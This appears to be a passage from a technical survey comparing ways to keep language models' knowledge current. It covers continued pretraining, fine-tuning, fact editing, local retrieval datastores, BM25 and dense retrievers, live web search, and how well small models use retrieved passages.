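| OLMo2 1B | 21.5 | 16.7 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | −1.1 |

Gains and losses went together. Across 191 comparisons with different models and training settings, the best-fitting line was

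$$\text{share lost} = 0.60 \times \text{share gained} + 0.025$$

An update that corrects 20% of the answers would thus make about 14.5% wrong, for a net gain of 5.5 points. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model that knows nothing still gets about half of true-or-false questions right by guessing. On thirteen tests of other abilities, every model's average stayed within one percentage point, and the largest drop on any one test was 6 points, in commonsense reasoning.

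It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from new facts. When Öncel and colleagues tested the models on questions from pages published after all of the training text, five of the six still improved. The mean gain was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main set of questions about events after the cutoff. The models could not have read those pages or any reports like them, so more recent background knowledge or a better grasp of news questions may also account for much of the gain on the main set.

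The training ran on one machine with eight H200 data-centre graphics cards, and performance levelled off within the first third of the run. A larger collection of 40 billion tokens, of lower average quality, helped only one of three models, and only slightly. LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, worked about as well if the matrices were large enough. It saved memory but not time. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the raw model before the instruction tuning that turns it into an assistant, so developers have to repeat that tuning after each update.

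They also suspect that models trained on more text per parameter have less room for new facts. The evidence is thin, because they tested only six models and Llama 3.1 8B did not fit the pattern. If they are right, continued pretraining will work worst on the small models people actually use, because developers train those models on very large amounts of text.

A single update can't show the effects of updating a model for many years, so *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated monthly updates from May 2013 to July 2024 on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on each new month's web pages forgot much of the older ones. Mixing older text into each update, called replay, largely prevented this. With replay and a learning rate that shrank over the years, a 3-billion-parameter model predicted web text nearly as well as a series of models retrained from scratch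 every two years, using 440 billion training tokens instead of 1.16 trillion.

Replay also brings back old values for facts that have changed. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it made models worse at predicting fast-changing material, such as Stack Overflow's programming answers and the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It helped with mathematics, where old text remains correct.

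### Fine-tuning on new documents

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on selected documents, or on questions and answers about them. In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft compared retrieval with fine-tuning on raw documents. Retrieval did better, both for facts the models had probably seen before and for new ones. The models learned new facts more easily when they saw them worded in many different ways.

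Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with events from 2024 and three models that were older than the events. They used over 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each meant to require more than one piece of information. Each question had four options, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 25%.

| Model | No update | Training on the articles | Retrieval from the articles | Training on questions |
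|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The test favoured training on questions, so the result is weaker evidence for updating weights than it appears. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same 200-token passages. The models had therefore trained on questions about the same passages in the same format, and Yang and colleagues report no results for events without training questions. Retrieval needed only the articles. The comparison may also be unfair to training on the articles, because that training used a fairly small LoRA and only one wording of each article.

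Jack Morris's *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is* (2025) gives an example of why wording matters. Morris trained a model on a financial report by the manufacturer 3M until it could reproduce the report perfectly, but it could no longer do much else with the text. When he asked it for a poem about 3M's financial year, it answered, "The passage of a passage is a poem."

His remedy is to have a language model write a large and varied training set about the same facts. He described a Stanford experiment in which training directly on a small collection made a model worse at answering questions about it. When trained on varied synthetic text, between 100 million and a billion tokens by his estimate, the model outperformed GPT-4 on the same questions. This method may be worthwhile for documents that stay valid for years, but a news service would need a new synthetic set for every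 day's articles.

### Editing single facts

Model editing changes a chosen fact by calculating new values for a few of the weights. The best-known method is ROME, published in 2022 by Meng and colleagues. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one layer as a lookup table. When the model reads "PayPal", the matrix receives a vector $k_*$ that represents the company and returns a vector that later layers use to produce facts about it. ROME first searches for a vector $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Enrique Lores", then replaces $W$ with

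$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit works. The matrix $C$ summarises the vectors that $W$ receives from ordinary text, and it steers the change away from the most common ones. For any other subject with vector $k$, the output shifts by

$$(v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

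which is usually small but rarely zero. A single edit does little harm, but the shifts from hundreds of edits can add up.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested this with real changes. They compared copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned 506,035 new or changed entries into questions and answers, leaving out retracted facts. ROME and two related methods made the model collapse within the first few hundred edits. At the average rate of about 3,350 entries a day, these methods would have failed within hours. WISE, which stores its changes in separate copies of some weights, avoided the collapse, but within 10,000 edits the model answered the questions no better than before editing.

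Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA did better than the specialised editing methods. It worked well for about 100,000 facts, roughly a month's worth, but accuracy then fell to its starting level or lower. Averaging each new set of LoRA weights with the earlier ones made the results much more stable.

Retrieval did best by a wide margin. Thede and colleagues stored every question with its answer and gave the model the two most similar entries. Near-perfect scores on the stored questions mean little, since the model only had to copy the answer. But it also got 78.6% right when they reworded the questions, and 66.2% when they rewrote them in the style of characters such as a pirate. Answering took at most twice as long. But as the store grew, accuracy on reworded questions about older facts fell, because newer entries took the right one's place among the two retrieved. A datastore, too, can therefore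 stop returning facts that nobody has changed or deleted.

Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combined two stored facts. To say which company makes the product that podcasts are named after, a model needs one entry linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The second entry is hard to find because the question doesn't mention the iPod. The retriever found both entries for only about 10% of such questions, and even then the models mostly failed to combine them.

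### The case for updating weights

Morris argues that developers neglect the weights. He points out that long contexts require a lot of computation. A transformer compares each token with every token in its context, so 4 tokens need 16 comparisons and 12 need 144. By his figures, a model that generates 10,000 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context generates only 130 a second with 128,000. He adds that models get worse at using the relevant part of their context as irrelevant text is added, and that results were very poor by about 10,000 tokens in one set of tests he cites. Training takes more computation at the start, but afterwards the model can answer without a long prompt.

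This is a strong argument against putting an entire document collection into the context, but a weaker one against retrieval, because the four chunks in Yang and colleagues' set-up total at most 4,000 tokens, however large the collection is.

Morris also objects that retrieval gives the model fragments of documents. Some questions depend on connections across many documents, and no way of splitting them will bring all the necessary pieces together. He admits that good examples are hard to find, but the podcast question is a simple example. Updating the weights didn't solve this problem either in tests by Thede and colleagues, where plain LoRA fine-tuning ended up at or below its starting accuracy on questions that combined two facts.

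There is also some evidence that retrieval can't fully replace recent training. Öncel and colleagues, who took their news questions from the Daily Oracle benchmark, report that its creators saw accuracy fall for more recent events even when models could retrieve articles. A model may need some recent background to understand what it retrieves, and continued pretraining could help provide it.

When an audience member asked Morris about frequently changing data, he agreed that training might be hard in the short term and said that people will probably always use retrieval as well. He imagined a large training run every day, with retrieval on top. Another listener described a company that keeps reversing a one-line policy and asked whether to retrain from the original model each time. Morris said that he didn't know and that it was hard, but he hoped a good strategy for generating training data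 would solve the problem. A third listener doubted that weights are the best place for information. Morris replied that he wasn't claiming they were, only that they offer a lot and hardly anyone uses them. By then he had co-founded a company that works on methods for training information into weights, so he had a stake in the question.

His proposal suits a large, stable collection that the model has never seen, such as a company's archive. He recommends looking things up when small amounts of new information arrive often. Updating the documents is therefore the better default for current facts, with occasional continued pretraining to refresh the model's background knowledge.

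### What current documents do not fix

A model with up-to-date documents can still give old answers, and researchers have built question sets to measure this. Vu and colleagues published an early one, FreshQA, in their 2023 paper FreshLLMs. Its 600 questions cover facts that never change, change slowly or change fast, along with questions that rest on a false premise. FreshLLMs also introduced a simple method, FreshPrompt, which puts search results into the prompt in date order, with the newest last.

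Hu and colleagues included 49 FreshQA questions in their tests of fast-changing facts, together with 31 from InfoDeepSeek, which is designed for searches in several steps, and 64 from SealQA, whose authors revised each question until leading models kept failing it. The results with and without search show how much the gain depends on the model:

| Model | FreshQA | InfoDeepSeek | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|
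| Qwen3-8B | 26.5% → 34.7% | 3.2% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 9.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.9% → 71.4% | 0.0% → 22.6% | 3.1% → 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% → 85.7% | 54.8% → 77.4% | 29.7% → 54.7% |

Qwen3.8-27B gained far more from search than Qwen3-8B, but it is both larger and newer, so size alone may not explain the difference. Such question sets also go out of date. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers and found that 76% of the errors were answers that had since changed.

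Part of the difficulty is that a model has no access to today's date unless the harness puts it in the prompt. Without the date, the model may misinterpret "latest" and add the wrong year to its search query. It also can't reliably work out how old its knowledge is, since some models' estimates of their own training cutoff are far off. Walters and colleagues began every prompt with the date, so Qwen3-8B's good results in their tests may not carry over to a harness that omits it.

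Even when given the current date, a model may fail to recognise that a particular fact is outdated. Walters and colleagues gave models short fact sheets about a person or a drug, each with one outdated line, and let them search. Qwen3-8B missed the outdated line in 33.1% of cases, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, missed it in 1.9%. Larger models can still make this mistake. Five months after Alex Chriss was replaced as PayPal's chief executive, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether he held the job. It searched for his name together with the job title, opened no pages and confirmed that he did.

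The retriever can also rank an old page above a new one. Dense retrievers compare meanings, and two versions of a footballer's page that differ only in his current club mean almost the same thing. When Walters and colleagues presented Qwen3-8B with 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, it accepted only one without documents, and rejected or declined to judge the rest. With search results, it accepted 16 of 49, because the search had returned evidence for the old answers.

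Sorting results by date, as FreshPrompt does, helps only if the dates are right and the newest page answers the question. Hu and colleagues found that models rely on dates. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages without changing the text. A website that republishes an old article under a new date can mislead a model in the same way. A newer page can also be accurate but about something slightly different, such as a national record when the question was about the world record.

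## Where the documents come from: local snapshots and live search

A small model can look up facts only in documents that someone has collected and indexed. The user can do this and keep the result on a local machine, or a search company can do it for the web and answer queries over the internet. The steps are similar, but the user can choose them and check the results only with a local copy.

### Building a local datastore

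The first step is to obtain the text, which for Wikipedia means downloading a dump, a dated file of its articles. From 12 to 14 August 2026, Huang, Yan and colleagues ran research agents on the English dump of 1 July for *DRBench Pro* (2026), so the agents had no access to anything added to Wikipedia in the previous six weeks.

Cleaning removes formatting codes, menus, duplicates and pages of little value. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built CompactDS, a datastore that covers roughly the same range of subjects as a model's training text but can run on one machine. They reduced 894 billion words of web text from Common Crawl to 172 billion, partly by using a classifier to score pages for educational value. They then added Wikipedia, books, textbooks, scientific papers, mathematics, code and forum posts,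 bringing the total to 380 billion words.

The next step is to cut documents into passages short enough for the model's context window. Lyu and colleagues split 639 million documents into 1.85 billion passages of 256 words. A cut can separate a fact from its subject. If one passage ends with "Bernardo Silva left Manchester City" and the next begins with "He signed for Real Madrid", a search for Silva's name may return only the first. Indexing only the beginning of each document makes the index smaller but loses text. *KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, followed the usual protocol for one of its test collections and indexed only the first 512 tokens of each document, which left out 13.5% of the key evidence.

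An index then makes the passages searchable by their words or by vectors. At query time, the harness can paste the best few passages into the prompt or give the model tools for searching and reading. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the agents had one tool that found relevant pages and another that returned up to 6,000 characters of a page at a time.

Refreshing the datastore means repeating these steps for new and changed documents. Replacing the encoder takes much more work, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable and the whole collection has to be encoded again. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) mention this as one reason they didn't start with an encoder. Many research datastores are never refreshed. According to Lyu and colleagues, the most common datastore in the RAG literature is a Wikipedia copy from December 2018.

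### Ranking by words and by vectors

BM25, the standard lexical method, scores a document $d$ for a query $x$ by adding up a contribution from each word $t$ that they share. In the form that Sunil and colleagues give, the score is

$$\text{BM25}(x,d) = \sum_{t \in x \cap d} \text{IDF}(t)\, \frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d) + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ appears in the document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. Its simplest version is $\ln(M/m)$ for a word that appears in $m$ of $M$ documents. The setting $k$ controls how much repetition counts, and $b$ controls how strongly the formula penalises long documents.

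Suppose that a collection has 1,000 passages of equal length, "Silva" appears in 10 of them and "Madrid" in 50. The IDF is then 4.6 for "Silva" and 3.0 for "Madrid". For the query "Silva Madrid", with $k = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, two passages get these scores:

| Passage | "Silva" | "Madrid" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 times | once | 4.6 × 1.46 + 3.0 × 1 = 9.7 |
| B | 6 times | never | 4.6 × 1.65 = 7.6 |

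A ranks first because it contains both words, and B gains little from its extra mentions of Silva.

A dense retriever scores a document by the dot product of the query's vector $\phi_q(x)$ and the document's vector $\phi_d(d)$:

$$\text{score}(x,d) = \phi_q(x)^{\top} \phi_d(d)$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the query "Silva's new team" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the passage "The midfielder joined Real Madrid" has (0.5, 0.9), and the passage "Silva scored twice for Manchester City" has (0.9, 0.3). The first passage scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78, so the first ranks higher. BM25 would give the first passage zero because it shares no words with the query.

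Word matching is more dependable for exact names and codes, while vectors help when the query and the document use different words. A system can also use both. In a test on Amazon product searches described in the blog post *search apis replaced by agents* (2026), GPT-5-mini reached a ranking score of 0.359 with vectors, 0.385 with word matching (BM25) and 0.410 with both, on a scale from 0 to 1.

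Many systems add a reranker, a model that reads the query together with each candidate document and scores the pair. Scoring a whole collection this way takes too long, so the reranker scores only the candidates that a faster method has found. Lin and colleagues point out that reranking also works on the results of a web search engine, whose index the user cannot access.

Lyu and colleagues estimated how much better ranking of retrieved passages could improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0% closed-book on three sets of exam questions and 63.0% with its best CompactDS results. From 100 retrieved passages per question, they then kept the three that most increased the probability of the correct answer. With these, the model reached 71.2%, slightly above the 70.1% that Llama 3.3 70B scored closed-book. No real retriever can select passages this way, because doing so requires the correct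 answer, but useful passages were often among the 100 candidates.

### Index sizes

The memory a dense index needs depends on the number of passages and the bytes stored for each one. The encoder Lyu and colleagues used for the first search produces 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 3,072 bytes per passage. For CompactDS, that comes to over 5 TB, far more than one ordinary server can hold in memory.

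Splitting each vector into 256 pieces and replacing each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a fixed list compresses the index to 456 GB. A search takes less than a second, partly because it covers only the groups of vectors closest to the query. Using 64 pieces per vector shrinks the index to 125 GB and lowers the average score on five benchmarks only from 55.1 to 54.1. By comparison, the 1.4-trillion-token datastore of Shao and colleagues needs over 12 TB of memory.

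The CompactDS figures in the table come from Lyu and colleagues. The memory figures for Wikipedia are estimates based on the same number of bytes per passage.

| Collection | Words | Passages | Full vectors | Compressed index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 2.2 billion | 21 million | 65 GB | 1.4 to 5 GB |
| Wikipedia, 2023 copy | 10.8 billion | 60.5 million | 186 GB | 4 to 15 GB |
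| CompactDS | 380.5 billion | 1.85 billion | over 5 TB | 125 to 456 GB |

The 2023 copy is probably so much larger because it includes other languages. A compressed index of either Wikipedia copy fits in a good laptop's memory, whereas CompactDS needs a large server. Keyword search needs even less memory, because a BM25 index can stay on disk and the program reads only the lists for the words in the query.

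Compression loses some accuracy, so CompactDS uses the compressed index only to find up to 1,000 candidates. It then ranks them using uncompressed vectors from a stronger encoder, GritLM-7B. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so at 2 bytes per number, storing the vectors for the whole collection would take about 15 TB of disk space. The system can compute them at query time instead, but this is slower. GritLM-7B is also nearly as large as the 8-billion-parameter model that reads the passages, so someone who chose a small model to save memory might need almost twice as much.

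### The limits of one vector per document

In 2025, Weller and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University proved a limit on dense retrieval that better training can't remove. When embeddings have a fixed number of dimensions, some combinations of documents can't be the top results for any query.

This is easiest to see in two dimensions. If ten document vectors all have the same length, they lie on a circle. The two that best match a query are always neighbours on that circle, so only 10 of the 45 possible pairs can be the top two.

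For the general case, write the relevance of each document to each query as a matrix, with $+1$ for relevant and $-1$ for irrelevant. Suppose that vectors with $D$ dimensions rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one. The matrix of their dot products has a rank of at most $D$. Each query has some cut-off between the scores of its relevant and irrelevant documents, and subtracting the cut-offs gives a matrix with the same signs as the relevance matrix. The subtraction raises the rank by at most one, so

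$$D \ge r - 1$$

where $r$, the sign rank, is the lowest rank of any matrix with those signs. The more varied the combinations of relevant documents, the higher $r$ can be.

Weller and colleagues also looked for the practical limit by adjusting vectors directly until every pair of documents could be the top two for some query. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that this works for up to about 1.7 million documents with 768 dimensions and 250 million with 4,096. The copy of English Wikipedia that *CORE* (2026) searched has about 6 million articles, which exceeds the estimate for 768 dimensions. Real encoders do much worse because they have to derive the vectors from text. Weller and colleagues tested them on simple statements about what people like, using questions such as "Who likes apples?" that each had two correct documents. Among 50,000 documents, leading encoders ranked fewer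 than 20% of the correct documents in the top 100, while BM25 found most of them.

The theorem still allows a search to find a single fact. Even in the two-dimensional example, each of the ten documents can rank first for some query. The limit matters for questions that need an unusual combination of documents, such as a list of everyone who has played for two particular clubs. BM25 largely avoids the problem because it effectively has one dimension per vocabulary word. Other remedies are to store several vectors per document, add a reranker or split the question into separate searches.

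### Snapshots compared with live search

| | Local snapshot | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What the owner has collected | Much of the web, except sites that block the search engine |
| Freshness | Up to the last refresh | Up to the engine's last visit to each page |
| Privacy | Queries can stay on the device | The search company receives every query |
| Repeatability | The same index gives the same results | Results change with the engine and over time |
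| Outages | Works offline | Needs a connection, and pages may refuse to load |
| Cost of access | Storage and memory | Usually a fee per query, often with a daily limit |

Live search covers more than a local snapshot, but how much more depends on the engine. In July 2024, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Google was the only search engine that still worked on Reddit, which had barred other crawlers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the engines behind chatbots typically return fewer than 30 results per query, often concentrated on a few websites that differ from engine to engine.

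Results can vary even within one search engine. Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021) had automated users enter the same queries about the 2020 US primaries into six search engines, with no personalisation. The results differed substantially between engines, and users of the same engine also saw discrepancies. This variation makes it difficult to reproduce an experiment or find out why a model gave a wrong answer, which is one reason developers often train search agents on a local collection.

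Lyu and colleagues paid Google $5 per 1,000 queries, with a limit of 10,000 queries a day. Many pages in the results failed to load or required proof that the visitor was human.

Lyu and colleagues also compared Google with CompactDS. Averaged over their benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.3% closed-book, 51.3% with Google and 55.1% with CompactDS. Wikipedia alone raised the score by only about one point. The comparison favours CompactDS somewhat, because they removed text resembling the test questions more strictly from the Google results. Exam questions also rarely depend on recent events, so live search's access to newer information was little help. QwQ 32B, a larger reasoning model, performed about equally well with either source. Google's main advantage was access to PDFs such as lecture notes, which CompactDS mostly lacks.

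Even with CompactDS, Llama 3.1 8B scored far below the 68.8% that Llama 3.3 70B reached closed-book. This is further evidence that retrieval does not bring small models level with much larger ones on questions that need reasoning as well as facts.

Search agents can do almost as well with a fixed document collection as with the live web. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) ran the same large Qwen model on both. In one harness, the model solved 59.0% of the questions at least once in eight attempts with the live web and 56.6% with the fixed collection. In another, the figures were 66.3% and 63.4%.

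Huang and colleagues found an advantage for the snapshot. Qwen3.8 Max, another large model, covered 47.9% of the expected content when it wrote reports from the Wikipedia dump and 36.5% when it used its own web search. But the researchers had built the tasks and the scoring from Wikipedia, and the local harness also divided each task into parts, so the source of the documents may not explain the whole difference.

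### Changing only the retriever

BrowseComp-Plus is a benchmark designed to isolate the effect of the retriever. It adapts BrowseComp, OpenAI's collection of questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. With BrowseComp, a change in score can come from the model, the search engine or the web itself. BrowseComp-Plus gives every agent the same 100,195 web documents for its 830 questions. It also marks the documents needed to answer each question, about six on average, so researchers can check whether an agent found the evidence.

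In the creators' own runs, dense retrieval clearly beat BM25. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Piika*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the settings were partly responsible. Their search agent, Piika, uses only BM25. According to an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026), each search retrieves up to 1,000 documents but initially shows the model only five excerpts. The model can then ask for more excerpts or read a document in parts.

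| Agent | Retriever | Evidence shown to the model | Accuracy | Cost of full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original harness | BM25 | 61.7% | 58.3% | $400 |
| GPT-5, original harness | Dense | 79.0% | 73.0% | $361 |
| GPT-5, Piika | BM25 | 62.7% | 74.6% | $95 |
| GPT-5.5, Piika | BM25 | 73.6% | 83.1% | $292 |

With GPT-5, Piika matched the dense retriever's accuracy at about a quarter of the cost. Much of the improvement probably came from how the harness presents documents, because Piika showed the model barely more of the evidence than the original BM25 agent did. A dense retriever in Piika might have done better still, but Hsu and colleagues did not test one.

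A separate test of BM25's settings, on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, is more informative about the retriever. Changing $k$ from 0.9 to 25 and $b$ from 0.4 to 1 raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. The default values suit short passages, but these documents average over 5,000 words. In the Silva example, $k = 25$ reverses the ranking, and passage B scores 23.2 to passage A's 15.8, because repeated words now count almost in full. A long document may mention a word once in passing, so repetition is better evidence of what it is about. Hsu and colleagues chose the settings using questions from the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

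Word matching can therefore be enough for a capable agent on this benchmark, but the study included no small models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models tested, had 94.1% of the evidence somewhere in its search results but answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly. BM25 also relies on the agent to think of words that the documents might contain, which could be harder for a small model.

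The best retriever also varies with the questions. *T-Search* (2026) tested the same agent with different retrievers. BM25 did best on two of the benchmarks but worse on BrowseComp-Plus, and a dense retriever with a reranker had the highest average score.

BrowseComp-Plus has a small collection for a test of web search. *CMASS* (2026) uses one about 5,500 times as large. Researchers who enlarged collections step by step obtained conflicting results:

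- In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), BM25's score fell from 74.7 to 50.5 as the collection grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. Dense retrieval scored 29.9 on the largest collection.
- *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) enlarged the BrowseComp-Plus collection to a million documents, and the accuracy of a BM25-based agent fell from 77% to 69%.
- *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) made a similar enlargement and tested the same BM25-based method with three models. Accuracy rose by 1 to 8 points.

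The last two studies added different kinds of documents, which may explain why their results conflict. *A New Role for Relevance* added long articles, which contain more words that match a query by chance. The other study may have added some documents that contained useful evidence.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave one GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions from SealQA and changed only the live search service. It answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. It often got different questions right with different services, and answered 44 of the 100 correctly with at least one of them. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the agent attempted each question only once per service.

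Before the agent opened a page, Brave's search results contained enough evidence for 30 questions, compared with 16 for each of the other services. Brave's results were also longer, with a median of about 7,800 tokens per question, compared with 2,700 for Firecrawl. A small model that rarely opens pages might benefit from Brave's fuller results, provided it can handle the extra text.

### When the answer is not in the collection

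A retriever normally returns the best passages it has, even if none of them contains the answer. The formula that Sunil and colleagues give for turning scores into weights shows how this information gets lost:

$$P(d \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\text{score}(x,d))}{\sum_{d' \in D} \exp(\text{score}(x,d'))}$$

Two passages with scores of 9.2 and 9.1 receive weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. Two with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 receive the same weights, because the weights depend only on the difference between the scores. The weights therefore don't indicate whether any passage is relevant. A developer can set a minimum score, or use a reranker whose scores estimate the probability that a passage is relevant, and return nothing when every candidate falls short. But if the threshold is too high, the system will also discard useful passages.

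Small collections lack answers about rare subjects most often. Suppose that a fact appears in $m$ documents of a large collection and a developer keeps a random share $p$ of them. The chance that at least one document with the fact remains is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

A snapshot with a random 2% of the documents has an 87% chance of including a fact that appears in 100 documents, 18% for one in 10 documents, and 2% for one in a single document. This chance is an upper limit on the expected hit rate, the share of questions for which a passage with the answer is among the top results. In a test with 2% of Wikipedia, covered in the next section, the hit rate was 0% for rare entities.

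A small model's memory is weakest on rare subjects, so a small random snapshot mostly repeats stable facts the model already has and lacks the ones the model needs. Keeping only the most popular articles makes the overlap worse. If storage is limited, it is better to choose documents by subject, such as all the manuals for a company's products, or to keep rare subjects and leave out popular ones. Popular pages are still worth including if their facts change, as with a footballer's current club.

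## Whether a small model uses the passage it is given

A retriever can find a page that gives Bernardo Silva's club as Real Madrid, and the model that reads it can still answer Manchester City. Accuracy therefore depends on both retrieval and reading:

$$\text{accuracy} = h\,r + (1-h)\,m$$

Here $h$ is the hit rate, $r$ is the chance of a right answer when a retrieved passage contains it, and $m$ is the chance of a right answer when no passage does, through memory or a lucky guess. A better retriever raises $h$, but even with a perfect retriever, accuracy is only $r$. Researchers measure $r$ separately by giving the model an oracle passage, chosen because it contains the answer.

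### Pandey's experiment

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size mostly fail at reading. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions usually need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The document collection held 500,000 passages of 100 words, about 2% of English Wikipedia.

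Pandey compared four conditions: no passages, passages from BM25, passages from a dense retriever, and an oracle passage at the top of the results. To find oracle passages, Pandey searched the same collection for text containing the reference answer, and found a match for 756 questions. Answers were scored by exact match, which requires an answer to be identical to the reference, ignoring capitalisation, articles and punctuation.

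Pandey also split the questions for each model into "known" questions, which the model answers correctly without passages, and "unknown" questions, which it does not. The table shows the share of right answers in each group for the 756 questions with an oracle passage.

| Model | Share known | Unknown, dense | Unknown, oracle | Known, dense | Known, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
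| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

With an oracle passage, the 7B model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had not known, and it got 41.6% of the questions it had known wrong. The smallest model knew just 11 questions, too few for its last two figures to be reliable. For the 1.5B and 3B models, the difference between oracle and ordinary passages on known questions was not statistically significant. Pandey took this as a sign that adding text does harm regardless of its quality.

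The fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, took a shorter test of 200 questions without oracle passages. It scored 24.0% closed-book and between 16.5% and 17.5% with retrieval. Changing the instructions did not help. In another 200-question test, the 3B model scored 19.5% closed-book, 12.0% when told to answer from the passages, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped.

A program sorted the 2,588 wrong answers to questions with oracle passages, which are passages known to contain the answer. In 61% of the 7B model's errors, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals. The 3B model also declined to answer some questions, such as who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber. Sometimes it picked the wrong name, as when it answered that Liam Neeson directed *Schindler's List*.

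### When retrieval does more harm than good

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many questions the model already knows. Let $p$ be the share of known questions, $g$ the share of unknown questions that retrieval turns into right answers, and $l$ the share of known questions that it turns into wrong ones. Pandey's formula for the net change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,g - p\,l$$

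For the 7B model, this calculation gives a loss of 3 points with dense retrieval (0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0) and a gain of 4.2 points with oracle passages (0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 = 4.2).

Setting $\Delta$ to zero and solving for $p$ gives the share of known questions above which retrieval does harm:

$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

| Model | Share known | Threshold, dense | Threshold, oracle |
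|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0% | 6.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6% | 10.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 13.5% | 26.0% |

Each model's share lies between its two thresholds, so all three did worse with ordinary retrieval and better with oracle passages. The thresholds are valid only if $g$ and $l$ stay the same as $p$ changes.

The size of the net effect is less certain than its sign. The 18.5% appears to be the 7B model's share of all 1,000 questions, while the gains and losses come from the 756 questions with an oracle passage. The published percentages and the total of 2,588 errors are consistent with 166 known questions among those 756, or 22.0%. Using 22.0%, the net effect would be a loss of 5.0 points with dense retrieval and a gain of 2.2 points with oracle passages.

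The collection was also unusually poor. The dense retriever's top five passages contained the answer for 28.2% of the Natural Questions items and 20.8% of the HotpotQA items. Even among the 756 questions that the collection could answer, the hit rate was at most about a third. Pandey had planned to include 500 questions from PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, but no retriever found an answer to any of them. The harm from ordinary retrieval therefore comes mostly from passages without the answer, and only the oracle results measure how well the models use a passage that contains it.

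### Other tests of the same models

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) got much better results from the same Qwen2.5 models in *The Distracting Effect*. They gave models the passage that human annotators had marked as answering each question in Natural Questions, and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere. Qwen2.5 3B scored 80.9% and the 7B model 82.4%, compared with 81.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Pandey's 7B model answered about 24% of all questions, known and unknown together, when given an oracle passage.

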